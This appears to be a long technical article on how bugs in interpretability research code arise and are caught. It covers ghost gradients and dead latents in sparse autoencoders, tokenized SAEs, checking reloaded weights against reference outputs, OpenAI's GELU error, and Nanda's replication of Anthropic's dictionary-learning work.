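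A lower training loss is also weak evidence that an SAE has improved. In the same set of updates, Jermyn and colleagues report replacing the L1 penalty with one that levels off for strong activations, so that it would not shrink them. The new SAEs were a Pareto improvement in L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret, and the most active ones fired on more than 10% of tokens. The team tried hard to fix this, failed, and set the idea aside. Anyone considering keeping a bug because it lowers the loss would also need to check whether the latents are interpretable, but Conerly's note reports only the loss.

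### Why the bug helped

In April 2024, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, the first author of the gated SAE paper, offered an explanation in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. He had tested ghost gradients on several kinds of activations, in language models ranging from a single-layer model to one with 2.8 billion parameters. The original ghost gradient loss kept latents alive and gave better SAEs than training with no remedy. But at the same L0, loss recovered was typically lower than with resampling, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's first report.

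Rajamanoharan differentiated the loss with respect to a dead latent's weights and found that each dead latent gets a larger update when there are fewer of them. This happens because the factor $\gamma$ scales their combined output to a fixed length, however many dead latents contribute.

Suppose the reconstruction error has length 10, so the dead latents' output must be scaled to length 5. One dead latent with a strength of 0.135 and a direction of length one needs $\gamma = 5/0.135 \approx 37$. A hundred such latents pointing the same way have a combined output of 13.5, so $\gamma$ is about 0.37. The gradient for each latent is proportional to $\gamma$, so the single latent gets an update 100 times as large. If the hundred directions are unrelated, their outputs partly cancel, and the single latent's update is closer to 10 times as large. In either case, a latent gets the largest update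 when it is almost the only dead one, although nothing about it requires a larger update.

To correct the error, Rajamanoharan multiplied the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead. In an SAE with 10,000 latents, this fraction is 0.0001 for one dead latent and 0.01 for a hundred. Multiplying it by the values of $\gamma$ above gives 0.0037 in both cases, so the size of the update no longer depends on the number of dead latents. This improved the SAEs in every language model he tried and made ghost gradients about as good as resampling.

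He then reproduced Anthropic's bug on purpose, treating all latents as dead for the first part of training. With the original loss, results kept improving as he extended this period from zero to 100,000 steps. At 4,096 activations per step, the longest period covered about 410 million activations, more than Bloom used in a whole training run. With the rescaled loss, the length of the period made hardly any difference.

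Rajamanoharan conjectured that marking every latent as dead spreads the update over all of them, so each gets a smaller one. The original loss benefits because its updates are too large, but the rescaled loss doesn't have this flaw. If he is right, Anthropic's bug partly made up for a weakness in the published method, and removing the bug exposed the weakness. His results fit this explanation but don't prove it. A more direct test would be to multiply the original loss by a small constant, keep the list of dead latents unchanged, and see whether the benefit is the same.

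In a footnote, he describes scaling the dead latents' output to half the length of the input activation, whereas Anthropic's recipe scales it to half the length of the reconstruction error. If an SAE misses 10% of the squared norm, the error is about 32% as long as the input, so half the input's length is about 1.6 times the error's length. The output would then be too long, and the gradient would tend to weaken the dead latents. Since the original loss did keep latents alive in his experiments, it is likely that his code followed Anthropic's recipe and that the footnote is loosely worded. The updates would grow as dead latents became fewer under either description.

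The experiments also revealed a problem with the exponential. Training occasionally broke down completely, and Rajamanoharan traced this to latents that fired strongly after the code had marked them as dead. The exponential grows quickly, reaching 148 for an input of 5. The breakdowns were more frequent when he treated all latents as dead. He solved the problem by capping the exponential at one for positive inputs, using $\exp(\min(z, 0))$. Bloom's faulty formula can be written $\exp(\max(z, 0))$, with max in place of min.

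| Latent's input $z$ | Original, $\exp(z)$ | Bloom's bug, $\exp(\max(z,0))$ | DeepMind's version, $\exp(\min(z,0))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.135, slope 0.135 | 1, slope 0 | 0.135, slope 0.135 |
| 5 | 148, slope 148 | 148, slope 148 | 1, slope 0 |

A truly dead latent always has a negative input, and for negative inputs DeepMind's version is identical to the original. A reviewer who compared the code with the published recipe would have to flag both changes, but could tell which one is harmful by computing the value and slope at a single negative input.

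Even after the rescaling, Rajamanoharan saw no compelling reason to switch from resampling to ghost gradients. He had also tried several of Anthropic's other training tips but adopted only one.

### Bug fixes mixed with other changes

In March 2024, Anthropic announced that several improvements it had recommended earlier no longer made a meaningful difference. The team had since made other changes to its training, "including bug fixes", which together had lowered the training loss. Anthropic added notes to its January and February pages directing readers to this announcement for its changed views on ghost gradients.

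The announcement does not separate the bug fixes from the other changes, so readers cannot tell whether ghost gradients had helped mainly by compensating for a bug elsewhere, or whether correct code had also needed them until a better training method came along. Other teams would have had no reason to expect the January finding to hold in their own code if it depended on Anthropic's bug, whereas otherwise it would have been a sound result that later work superseded. To find out, the team would have had to fix only the bugs in the old setup, then train SAEs with and without ghost gradients.

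Anthropic published the new setup in April. It uses neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of latents are dead at the end of training. The change that the team considers most important is in the sparsity penalty:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert W_{dec,i} \rVert_2$$

Here $W_{dec,i}$ is the direction of latent $i$. The older setup had to keep every direction at length one to prevent training from bypassing the penalty. The new penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the length of its direction, so it no longer needs this constraint.

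In another change, the coefficient $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises to its full value over the first 5% of training steps. In February, Anthropic's researchers had suggested that the L1 penalty kills many latents before they find a useful direction, and a gradual start gives latents more time. The team did not test every change separately, so some may be unnecessary.

In the 1% figure, a latent counts as dead if it has not fired for 10 million samples, whereas the January recipe used a threshold of two million tokens. A latent that fires about once in five million tokens would often count as dead under the older rule but usually as alive under the newer one, so it is hard to measure how much dead latents declined from the earlier setup. However, the team also tried resampling and ghost gradients in the new setup, and neither lowered the loss.

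### An error that held back the new method

In the ghost-gradient cases, the bug was in code that researchers were using to show a gain. A bug in a new method's code can also make the gain look too small, as happened with tokenized SAEs. The method in *Tokenized SAEs* adds a table with one vector for every token in the language model's vocabulary. For an activation at token $t$, the reconstruction is

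$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

The idea comes from observing that an activation often resembles the one the language model computes for the same token without context. Ordinary SAEs use many latents to reproduce this part of the activation. If the table supplies that part, the latents can represent what the context adds. The table starts from the activations of single tokens, and training then adjusts it.

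The developers report lower reconstruction error at the same L0 for two types of SAE. On GPT-2 small, a tokenized SAE typically reached an ordinary SAE's final score in about an eighth of the training time. In three layers of Pythia 1.4B, the increase in the language model's loss caused by the SAEs fell from 0.076 to 0.045, from 0.081 to 0.055 and from 0.155 to 0.121. The tokenized SAEs also had more dead latents, sometimes twice as many as the baseline.

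A reader wondered whether the table helped only by making the SAE bigger. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the table tripled the total size of the developers' SAEs. The developers had trained both kinds at several sizes. The tokenized SAEs had 8 to 32 times as many latents as an activation has numbers, and the ordinary ones had 4 to 64 times as many. But one of the developers then disclosed a bug in this comparison. The tables had stayed at their starting values throughout training, so he considered those tokenized SAEs far from optimal.

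The bug handicapped only the tokenized SAEs, so it did not produce their lead over ordinary SAEs in that comparison. If anything, the lead should have been larger. The same may be true of other results, since the developers' notes on their downloadable files describe the tables as held fixed in the sweep over sparsity levels too.

The developer lacked the computing power to repeat the whole comparison, but he added results from the working version to the plot, next to those with the fixed tables. He reported that a tokenized SAE at 8 times the activation size beats an ordinary one at 64 times. He also mentioned that the larger SAE was improving slightly faster towards the end of training, which had stopped after 130 million tokens. Longer training might have narrowed the gap.

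Even this comparison is not quite at equal size. On GPT-2 small, the tokenized SAE has about 56,400 vectors (6,144 latents and 50,257 table entries), while the ordinary SAE has 49,152. For each token, the tokenized SAE also uses one table entry in addition to 30 active latents, while the baseline uses only 30 active latents. The reader proposed giving the ordinary SAE about 56,000 latents, reducing the tokenized one to 29 active latents so that both use 30 vectors at a time, and training both on 300 million tokens. The developer agreed that this was fair and said he would look into it. Without that test, part of the lead could still come from the extra vectors, which correcting the table's training would not remove.

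### Which side the error favours

When a bug turns up in a published comparison, it helps to ask first which method it favoured. If it made the new method worse, as happened with tokenized SAEs, the reported gain is probably too small. A bug that made the old method worse, or the new one better, casts doubt on the gain. A bug in shared code, such as the code that collects activations, can favour either method, because one may be more sensitive to it.

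Reading the code often suggests how a bug affects the results, but that prediction can be wrong. In February 2024, Anthropic's code had a bug that marked live latents as dead, and the loss was lower with the bug, though anyone reading the code would have expected it to do harm. Expecting harm is more plausible for the tokenized SAEs, because working code trains the table to reduce the loss. Readers can check this against the developer's plot, which shows results with fixed and trained tables together.

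Researchers should then rerun both methods with the corrected code, including the one the bug did not seem to affect. That method's old results may come from a different dataset, a different number of tokens or an earlier version of the shared code, any of which could explain a new difference between the methods. If someone chose $\lambda$ or the learning rate while the bug was present, those values may suit only the faulty code and make the corrected method look weaker than it is until someone retunes it. It makes sense to run the corrected code with the old settings to isolate the bug's effect, then retune and run it again to see how well the method performs.

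Bloom's case shows why everything else should stay the same. He first compared a large SAE with resampling to a small one with faulty ghost gradients. To isolate the technique, he needed three SAEs of the small size: one without ghost gradients, one with the faulty version and one with the correct version. If the first two had the same number of dead latents, the faulty code did nothing useful. The difference between the first and the third would measure what ghost gradients contribute. Training each version with several seeds would show whether that difference is larger than chance variation.

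### What replaced ghost gradients

Many current setups still include a loss term that acts on dead latents. Researchers often train TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token, with an extra loss called AuxK. Like ghost gradients, it trains dead latents to predict the reconstruction error. The developers of tokenized SAEs called AuxK a promising remedy for their own dead latents, though they had not yet tried it.

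A later Anthropic recipe, on the Transformer Circuits Thread site, trains SAEs with JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. The recipe adds a small penalty for latents that stay below their threshold, which pushes them back towards firing. It doesn't need the exponential or the two scaling factors of ghost gradients, so there are fewer places for the kind of mistake described above. *Anthropic’s JumpReLU training method is really good* implements the recipe in SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the resulting SAEs seemed to do better than BatchTopK SAEs, which use a variant of TopK, when a probe was limited to 16 latents, but only at high L0.

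It may also be possible to prevent most latents from dying. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces the problem to a few positions in the activation vector that have large values on every input. These positions add a nearly constant amount to each latent's input. If that amount is −50 for a latent and the rest of its input varies between −10 and 10, the latent can never fire, so it is dead before training begins. In many networks, especially in biology and vision, 50% to 95% of latents end up unused.

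The researchers subtract the average activation before training, which eliminated dead latents in every model they tested. Bloom's SAEs already did something similar. They subtracted the decoder bias from every activation, and he initially set that bias to the geometric median, a kind of average that extreme values affect less. He had noticed that this seemed to help against dead latents, so it may be another reason so few of his latents died while the ghost-gradient code was not working.

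## Loading published weights into new code

Repeating an experiment usually means training the model again, which can take days. If the developers have published their trained weights, other researchers can check part of the code without retraining. They write new code for the model, load the published weights into it, and see whether it reproduces the published outputs or scores. This works for a language model, a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and can expose errors in the code that runs or scores the model.

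### What a weights file leaves out

A weights file holds named matrices and lists of numbers but not the program that uses them, so the new code has to supply the activation function, the order of the steps and various constants. Loading fails if a matrix has the wrong shape, but not if one of these details is wrong. For example, Google's Gemma models multiply each token's embedding by the square root of the embedding's dimension, a factor of 48 for Gemma 2 2B. If the new code omits this step, every matrix still loads and the model still produces text.

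The researcher therefore runs the old and new code on the same input and compares the results. Feeding both versions the same token IDs is safer than feeding them the same text, because tokenizers can differ in unexpected ways. In *Contributing*, a guide for programmers working on the interpretability library TransformerLens, the developers warn that the tokenizer for Cohere's models adds a start token even though the settings file turns this off.

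The outputs to compare are the logits, the scores a language model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The tutorial *building gpt 2 from scratch mechanistic interpretability view* loads reference weights into newly written GPT-2 code and checks that the next-token predictions match. This catches a transposed matrix or a missing bias. But checking only the most likely token can miss smaller errors, because that token often stays the same when all the logits are slightly wrong.

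TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* describes a more exact procedure, which compares the new code with the same model in Hugging Face's `transformers` library. Both versions use 32-bit numbers and the plain implementation of attention, because faster implementations can hide bugs. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, has to be off. The tests start with a single token, then move to texts of five to ten tokens, and then to longer ones.

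According to the guide, most bugs show up with one token. But a single token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1. Errors in how the code handles positions, or the queries and keys that normally determine attention, can therefore appear only with two or more tokens.

If the logits disagree, the researcher compares the two versions stage by stage, starting with the embeddings and continuing through each layer. The first stage that disagrees shows where the bug is, because the error carries into every later stage. If the embeddings are already wrong, the code may lack a scaling step like Gemma's. If the queries, keys and values match but the attention output doesn't, the code may have split the numbers among the attention heads incorrectly.

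The same procedure works for an SAE. The researcher gives both versions identical activation vectors and compares their encoder pre-activations, latents and reconstructions. Comparing L0 and loss recovered is worthwhile only after that, because these metrics also depend on the language model, the text and the scoring code.

### Telling rounding from a bug

Two correct programs rarely give results that match to the last digit. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), 32-bit floating-point numbers hold about seven decimal digits, and the order of additions affects the result. For example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 1.

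A comparison therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. The TransformerLens developers give these values from experience with their own code:

| Number format and attention | Largest difference expected from rounding |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, plain attention | 0.00005 (0.0001 or more is suspicious) |
| 32-bit, faster attention | 0.0005 |
| bfloat16, plain attention | 0.01 |

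Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so two logits in that range either match exactly or miss the 0.01 limit by a wide margin. AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its own AI chips, avoids a fixed limit. It divides the new code's error by the error that bfloat16 causes in the reference model:

$$R = \frac{\lVert \text{new code} - \text{reference in 32-bit} \rVert}{\lVert \text{reference in bfloat16} - \text{reference in 32-bit} \rVert}$$

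A value near 1 means that the new code is about as far from the accurate result as rounding alone would put it.

A small bug and accumulated rounding can produce differences of the same size. To tell them apart, the TransformerLens developers recommend repeating the comparison with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits. Doing so shrinks a difference due to rounding by roughly eight orders of magnitude but leaves one due to a bug about the same.

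Identical weights do not guarantee identical outputs. *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16* (Bakshi, 2025) compares two copies of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. Bakshi loaded one copy in bfloat16 and converted the other to bfloat16 after loading. All 273 sets of weights matched, but on a three-token prompt only 34.6% of the logits were equal, and the average difference was 0.076. The average difference between the two copies' layer outputs grew from 0.002 after the first layer to 0.148 after the thirtieth.

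Bakshi suspected rounding but left the cause open. It seems to lie between the first layer's queries, keys and values, which were identical, and its attention output, where the difference first appeared. The logits that Bakshi printed for the first token were also identical. If all of that token's logits matched, they would make up 33.3% of all the logits and account for nearly all the matches.

Between these two stages, the model rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The program computes the rotation speeds itself and doesn't save them with the weights. Converting the whole model afterwards probably rounded these speeds to bfloat16, while the other copy kept them in 32-bit. Using 32-bit speeds in both copies would test this explanation. If it is correct, neither comparing the weights nor running a one-token test could have revealed the difference.

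### Different weights, same function

Two sets of weights can differ in almost every number and still compute the same function. TransformerLens changes weights to make models easier to analyse, and *further comments*, a set of notes on the library, derives the main changes.

The first concerns LayerNorm, a step that GPT-2 applies whenever a component reads from the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation to give $\tilde{x}$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight $w$ and adds a bias $b$. The next layer then applies its own matrix $W$ and bias $c$. Both learned steps can be combined:

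$$W(w \odot \tilde{x} + b) + c = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(w)\big)\,\tilde{x} + (Wb + c)$$

Folding merges LayerNorm's scale $w$ and bias $b$ into the next layer. If LayerNorm doubles an entry and the next layer triples it, the combined matrix multiplies it by six. The model's predictions stay the same, but the activation right after LayerNorm is now $\tilde{x}$ instead of $w \odot \tilde{x} + b$, where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A probe trained on one will not work properly on the other.

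Folding can also conflict with other tools. The Tuned Lens, which turns a model's intermediate activations into predictions, applies the last LayerNorm itself. Its tutorial loads GPT-2 with folding switched off so that the LayerNorm's learned weights aren't applied twice.

The second change is centring. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so TransformerLens can remove it earlier, from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, without affecting the model's own layers. The activation (3, 5, 10), for example, becomes (−3, −1, 4). But an SAE usually reads the residual stream without a LayerNorm in front of it, so it gets different numbers. Someone who trained an SAE on raw activations and reloads it with centring on could see a worse reconstruction, even though the SAE's weights and code are correct. Centring also changes what models such as Llama compute, because they use RMSNorm, which doesn't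 subtract the mean.

Centring shifts all of the model's output logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0, −1). An equality test on the logits would fail here with a difference of 1, ten thousand times the usual limit. Comparing log-probabilities avoids this false alarm.

SAE weights allow a similar change, because a latent's strength and the length of its decoder direction can trade off against each other. In its January 2025 training recipe, Anthropic uses this to convert a trained SAE so that every direction has length one. For a latent whose direction has length $s$, the conversion is

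$$W_{enc}' = s\,W_{enc}, \qquad b_{enc}' = s\,b_{enc}, \qquad W_{dec}' = W_{dec}/s, \qquad b_{dec}' = b_{dec}$$

These formulas are enough for an SAE with ReLU, but Anthropic's recipe uses JumpReLU, and the formulas omit its thresholds. For example, a latent with a direction of length 0.5, a threshold of 1 and an input of 1.5 fires and adds a vector of length 0.75 to the reconstruction. After the conversion, its input is 0.75, so it stays off unless the threshold is also scaled, to 0.5. Anthropic's own code may well do this, but a programmer who used only the four formulas would get a different SAE. Comparing reconstructions before and after the conversion would immediately reveal the difference.

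Published weights may also depend on a trick in the original code. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* describes a version of GPT-2 without LayerNorm. To use it in another interpretability library, a programmer must first divide the stored LayerNorm weights by a million to undo what the post calls a "hacky" removal.

### How interpretability libraries test themselves

Most researchers use a library to read and change a language model's activations instead of writing the model's code themselves. A bug in that library can affect every method they compare. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, distinguishes two approaches. TransformerLens traditionally rewrote each model in its own code, which gives all models the same layout but can introduce small numerical differences. NNsight adds access to activations while running the original Hugging Face code, which avoids differences caused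 by rewriting the model.

TransformerLens 3.0 moves closer to the second approach. Its new system, TransformerBridge, keeps the raw Hugging Face weights by default, whereas the older HookedTransformer folds and centres them. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* lays out the tests for a newly supported model in phases. The first phase compares the bridge with Hugging Face. The second and third compare it with HookedTransformer, first with raw weights and then with folded and centred ones. If only the third phase fails, the bug is probably in the weight processing, and the programmer can find it by switching on the changes one at a time.

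A model must score 100% in the first phase to pass. In the next two, 75% is enough as long as the logits and the loss match. A fourth phase rates the quality of generated text, but a low rating doesn't fail the model. The developers note that a model can pass overall and still have a bug, such as a wrong rule for the start token, that shows up only as a slightly low text score.

The older HookedTransformer code is less thoroughly tested. The developers have switched off its main test suite because of a problem with their automated testing, so changes to its internals are "essentially untested" at that level. They also say that differences between the two systems have been a steady source of bugs.

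The nnterp library is a thin layer on top of NNsight that gives the parts of different models the same names. Each time a user loads a model, it checks that activations have the right shape, that attention probabilities sum to one and that changing an activation changes the output. Dumas reports that these checks caught a serious problem on the first day. Since version 4.54 of `transformers`, the layers of Qwen and Llama models return their activations directly instead of inside a tuple. Researchers' code often takes the first item of a layer's output, which used to be the activations of all texts in the batch but is now the activations of the first text only. Many experiments kept running with this error.

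These are not equality tests. A model with the wrong activation function would pass all of them, because it would still produce the right shapes and attention probabilities that sum to one. Dumas calls them sanity checks, and nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* adds that renaming could still cause differences from Hugging Face in unusual cases.

Some mismatches are already documented. Mixtral sends each token through only the few feed-forward modules, called experts, that score highest for it. When two scores are nearly equal, a rounding difference can change which expert is used, and the output then changes by much more than rounding alone would explain. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the error in the logits in half precision. The developers suggest leaving the weights unprocessed or using a more precise number format.

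A passed test also applies only to the hardware and software versions used. mistovek016, in *[Bug Report] Qwen gives nonsensical output when used on 'mps'*, describes a Qwen model that produced gibberish on a MacBook's graphics processor but worked normally on a cloud GPU. The reference implementation's outputs can also change between versions. In the forum thread *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions*, users discuss GPT-2 outputs that changed after upgrading Hugging Face's library, and one suggests restoring the older masking code. A researcher who reloads weights years later may need the old version of the library to reproduce the published numbers.

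### OpenAI's GELU error

In May 2023, OpenAI published a project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward modules of GPT-2 XL. To score an explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, and the code compared these predictions with the neuron's real activations. The scores therefore depended on running GPT-2 correctly.

On 30 August, OpenAI added a notice to its repository *Automated interpretability* (2023), saying it had found a bug in how it ran the GPT-2 models for both the paper and the published datasets. GPT-2's neurons use an activation function called GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the team had used "an optimized GELU implementation" instead of the original one. For GPT-2 small, the activations differed from the correct values by a median of 0.0090, rising to 0.0252 at the 90th percentile, 0.0839 at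 the 99th and 0.1736 at the 99.9th. OpenAI described the model's behaviour as very similar with either version.

The notice doesn't name the optimised variant. GPT-2's original formula, which *Architecture note* also gives, is

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) \approx 0.5\,x\,\Big(1 + \tanh\big(\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(x + 0.044715\,x^3)\big)\Big)$$

This approximates the exact GELU, $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Another common approximation, which is faster to compute, is $x\,\sigma(1.702x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

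| Input | GPT-2's original | Exact GELU | Gap | Sigmoid version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84119 | 0.84134 | 0.00015 | 0.84580 | 0.0046 |
| 2 | 1.95460 | 1.95450 | 0.00010 | 1.93566 | 0.0189 |

The exact function differs from GPT-2's original by at most about 0.0005, while OpenAI's median error was 0.0090. The sigmoid version differs by up to about 0.021, so it fits the reported errors better. But errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones and can grow, so the size of the reported errors doesn't prove which function the team used.

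A stage-by-stage comparison with the original GPT-2 code would have found the bug. The TransformerLens developers become suspicious when errors reach 0.0001. The median error here is 90 times that, and using 64-bit numbers would not have reduced it. Someone who checked only the text that GPT-2 produced would probably have missed the bug.

OpenAI's notice did not include new scores for the explanations or the size of the errors for GPT-2 XL, the model in the main dataset. A shift of 0.009 should hardly affect the score of a neuron whose activations range over several units, but it could matter more for a neuron whose activations are always weak.

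New code that loads published weights has to use the same version of GELU that the weights were trained with. A model trained from random weights can use a different version, because its weights adapt to whichever function the code contains. *Architecture note* points out that nanoGPT, a popular codebase for training GPT-2-style models, uses the exact GELU and trains well.

### Scoring old and new weights with old and new code

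Suppose a new SAE scores higher than an old one, but its developers have also rewritten their code. A typical comparison takes the old score from an earlier paper, which used the old code, and sets it against the new SAE's score under the new code. The weights and the code have both changed, so the difference between the two scores can't show which of them produced the gain. If both sets of weights are available, the researcher can run each through each version of the code. In this invented example, a higher score is better:

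| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| New weights | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The published gain would be 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Changing only the code adds 0.08 in each row, and changing only the weights adds 0.02 in each column, so four-fifths of the apparent improvement comes from the code.

This doesn't show which version of the code is right. The old code may have underrated both SAEs, or the new code may overrate them. Either way, the new weights are better by only 0.02. The next step is to find out why the old weights score 0.80 in the old code and 0.88 in the new code.

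The gain from changing the code can depend on the weights. If the new weights had scored 0.60 under the old code, changing the code would add 0.30 for them and only 0.08 for the old weights. One possible reason is that the old code can't run the new SAE properly, perhaps because it ignores JumpReLU thresholds. In that case, the 0.60 wouldn't measure the quality of the new weights. It therefore makes sense to check that both versions of the code give the same latents and reconstructions for the same weights before comparing scores.

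### OpenAI's GPT-2 weights in someone else's code

In a recent comparison of language models, a scoring bug changed many of the numbers but not the main result. For *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) loaded OpenAI's published weights into his own code to compare them with GPT-2-style models he had trained. Two of his models predicted web text slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-2 small, with losses of about 3.42 against 3.50, but OpenAI's model was consistently better at following instructions.

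To measure this, Thomas trained each model further on example instructions and answers, and measured its loss on held-out examples after every epoch (one pass through the data). Training stopped when that loss rose. The code was then supposed to restore the weights from the previous epoch, and GPT-5.5 graded the resulting model's answers.

Thomas had asked ChatGPT to review a draft of his article, and ChatGPT found a bug in this code. In PyTorch, the command he used to save the weights returns references to the live weights, not a copy. Further training therefore changed the saved weights too, and restoring them did nothing, so every model was evaluated with weights from one epoch later than intended.

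Thomas fixed the bug and evaluated all 16 models again. These are the scores, out of 100, for OpenAI's two models and three of his own:

| Model | Old score (rank) | New score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-2 medium | 41.62 (1) | 42.41 (1) |
| OpenAI GPT-2 small | 26.73 (2) | 26.11 (2) |
| Thomas, trained on eight A100 GPUs (40 GB) | 20.71 (3) | 19.45 (4) |
| Thomas, JAX version without attention biases or dropout | 14.66 (11) | 20.72 (3) |
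| Thomas, trained locally on FineWeb | 13.73 (13) | 8.93 (16) |

OpenAI's models kept the first two places after the fix. GPT-2 small led the best of Thomas's models by 6.0 points before it and by 5.4 afterwards. Thomas treats a change of a point or two as grader noise, so his main finding still held. But his own models changed order, with one rising from eleventh place to third and another falling to last.

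These changes don't measure the effect of the bug alone. Thomas also started using all the held-back examples, where the old code used only the first five batches, and this can change when training stops. He also suspects that he set dropout incorrectly for the JAX models the first time. To isolate the bug, he could have saved a real copy of the weights after every epoch of a single training run. He could then have compared the score of the last copy, which the faulty code used, with that of the copy before it, which the code should have used.

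OpenAI's weights reached a loss of 3.50 when loaded into Thomas's code, which would be unlikely if the code ran GPT-2 incorrectly in some major way. His models' weakness therefore probably comes from how he trained them. Thomas next tested whether OpenAI had simply trained on more data, but a bug in his original training code could also explain the weakness.

Reloading published weights can't rule out a bug in the training code, because it never runs that code. The ghost gradients in Joseph Bloom's training code did not work, but his SAEs for GPT-2 would still give the same latents in any correct program. The tokenized SAEs whose lookup tables had stayed at their starting values would also have passed this check, since new code would load the same values the old code had saved.

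## Writing the method again from its description

Reloading weights cannot reveal bugs in the training code, so researchers have to train the method again to find them. Rerunning the original program repeats its bugs, so a stricter check is a reimplementation, in which researchers write new code from the paper's description without copying the old code.

### Three kinds of repeat

Researchers may say they have replicated a result when they have run the same code with a new seed, written new code from the same description, or tested the same claim in a new experiment. These repeats expose different errors:

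| Repeat | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, new seed | a result that depended on chance | a bug, because every run contains it |
| New code, same description | bugs in the original code and details missing from the paper | a mistake in the description, which the new code repeats |
| New experiment, same claim | a result that holds only for one language model, dataset or score | the reason for a different result |

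Ten runs of Joseph Bloom's ghost-gradient code, for example, would all have computed the wrong exponential, but a programmer who worked only from the published formula would probably have avoided the error.

A different result is easiest to interpret if only the code has changed. Ideally, researchers first run the rewritten code on the original language model and data, and move to another model once the results match. Outsiders often can't do this because companies keep many of their models private. The outsiders' code, model and data then all differ from the original, so a different result may come from a bug in either program or from a real difference between the models.

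Rewriting the method is the only one of these checks that tests the training code from end to end, so it can expose a bug that nobody suspected. Comparing code with equations covers one line at a time, and correcting an error requires having already found it. Running the old program again covers every step but gives no independent result to compare against.

Writing the method again exposes details that the paper left out. A paper may mention shuffling the activations, but a programmer has to decide how many to hold in memory and when to replace them. Each such choice could make the new result differ from the published one.

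### Nanda's replication of *Towards Monosemanticity*

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable latents from a one-layer language model at Anthropic. Later that year, Neel Nanda repeated the work with his own code and published the results as *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He used gelu-1l, an openly available one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on two billion tokens.

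The core results seemed to hold. The SAE recovered 92% of the loss, compared with 25% when he replaced every activation with the average. Excluding latents that hardly ever fired, six of the first eight he looked at seemed interpretable. This check was informal, but it supports the broad claim that an SAE can find interpretable latents in such a model.

The detailed figures for rare and dead latents did not match. About 60% of Nanda's latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and none were completely dead. In Anthropic's main SAE, 7% were this rare and 4% were dead. Nanda suspected that the difference came from how he handled inactive latents. He reset their weights to random values, while Anthropic used a complex scheme to choose new ones.

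He reset any latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. Late in training, the rare latents drifted just above this limit, so his code stopped resetting them. This may have added to the 60%. When he later trained SAEs on a two-layer model with the same settings, he got dead latents but few very rare ones. He had also switched from training on the neurons' activations to training on the feed-forward module's output, so he could not tell whether the new model or this switch was responsible.

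Anthropic's researchers advised Nanda that a training batch should contain as few tokens as possible from the same text, so he kept a large buffer of activations, shuffled it, and refilled it whenever it was half empty. His post gives the buffer's size as 1.5 million prompts of 128 tokens. In a 16-bit format, that would take up about 790 gigabytes, but his graphics card, an A6000, has 48. He probably meant 1.5 million tokens, which would need about 6 gigabytes. Anyone rewriting his code from the post would have to work this out.

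Nanda also disclosed a bug in his own code. Decoder directions should keep a length of one, but his code removed the part of each gradient that pointed along the direction without rescaling the direction afterwards. A step at right angles to a vector always makes it slightly longer. If each step has a length of 0.01, the squared length grows by 0.0001 per step, and after 10,000 steps the vector is about 1.41 times as long as at the start. Nanda's run had nearly 490,000 steps, although their sizes will have varied. The longer directions would have weakened the L1 penalty.

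Nanda wrote that the bug may have affected his other results. The broad claim held despite the bug, so a successful replication does not prove that the new code is correct or rule out a bug of similar size in Anthropic's code.

### The direction that rare latents shared

Nanda also found that the rare latents had nearly identical encoder vectors but decoder vectors that pointed in many different directions, which the original paper had not reported. Of the encoder vectors, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together.

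Nanda then trained a second SAE with a new seed. The average encoder vector of its rare latents had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with that of the first SAE. He took this as evidence that the direction was a real property of the language model, but could not find out what it represented. When he forced a new SAE to avoid the direction, its rare latents clustered around a different direction.

In February 2024, Anthropic traced the direction to a few neurons in the language model that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The rare latents had almost all their encoder weight on these neurons. Other latents had similar weight on them, but also had high weight on other neurons.

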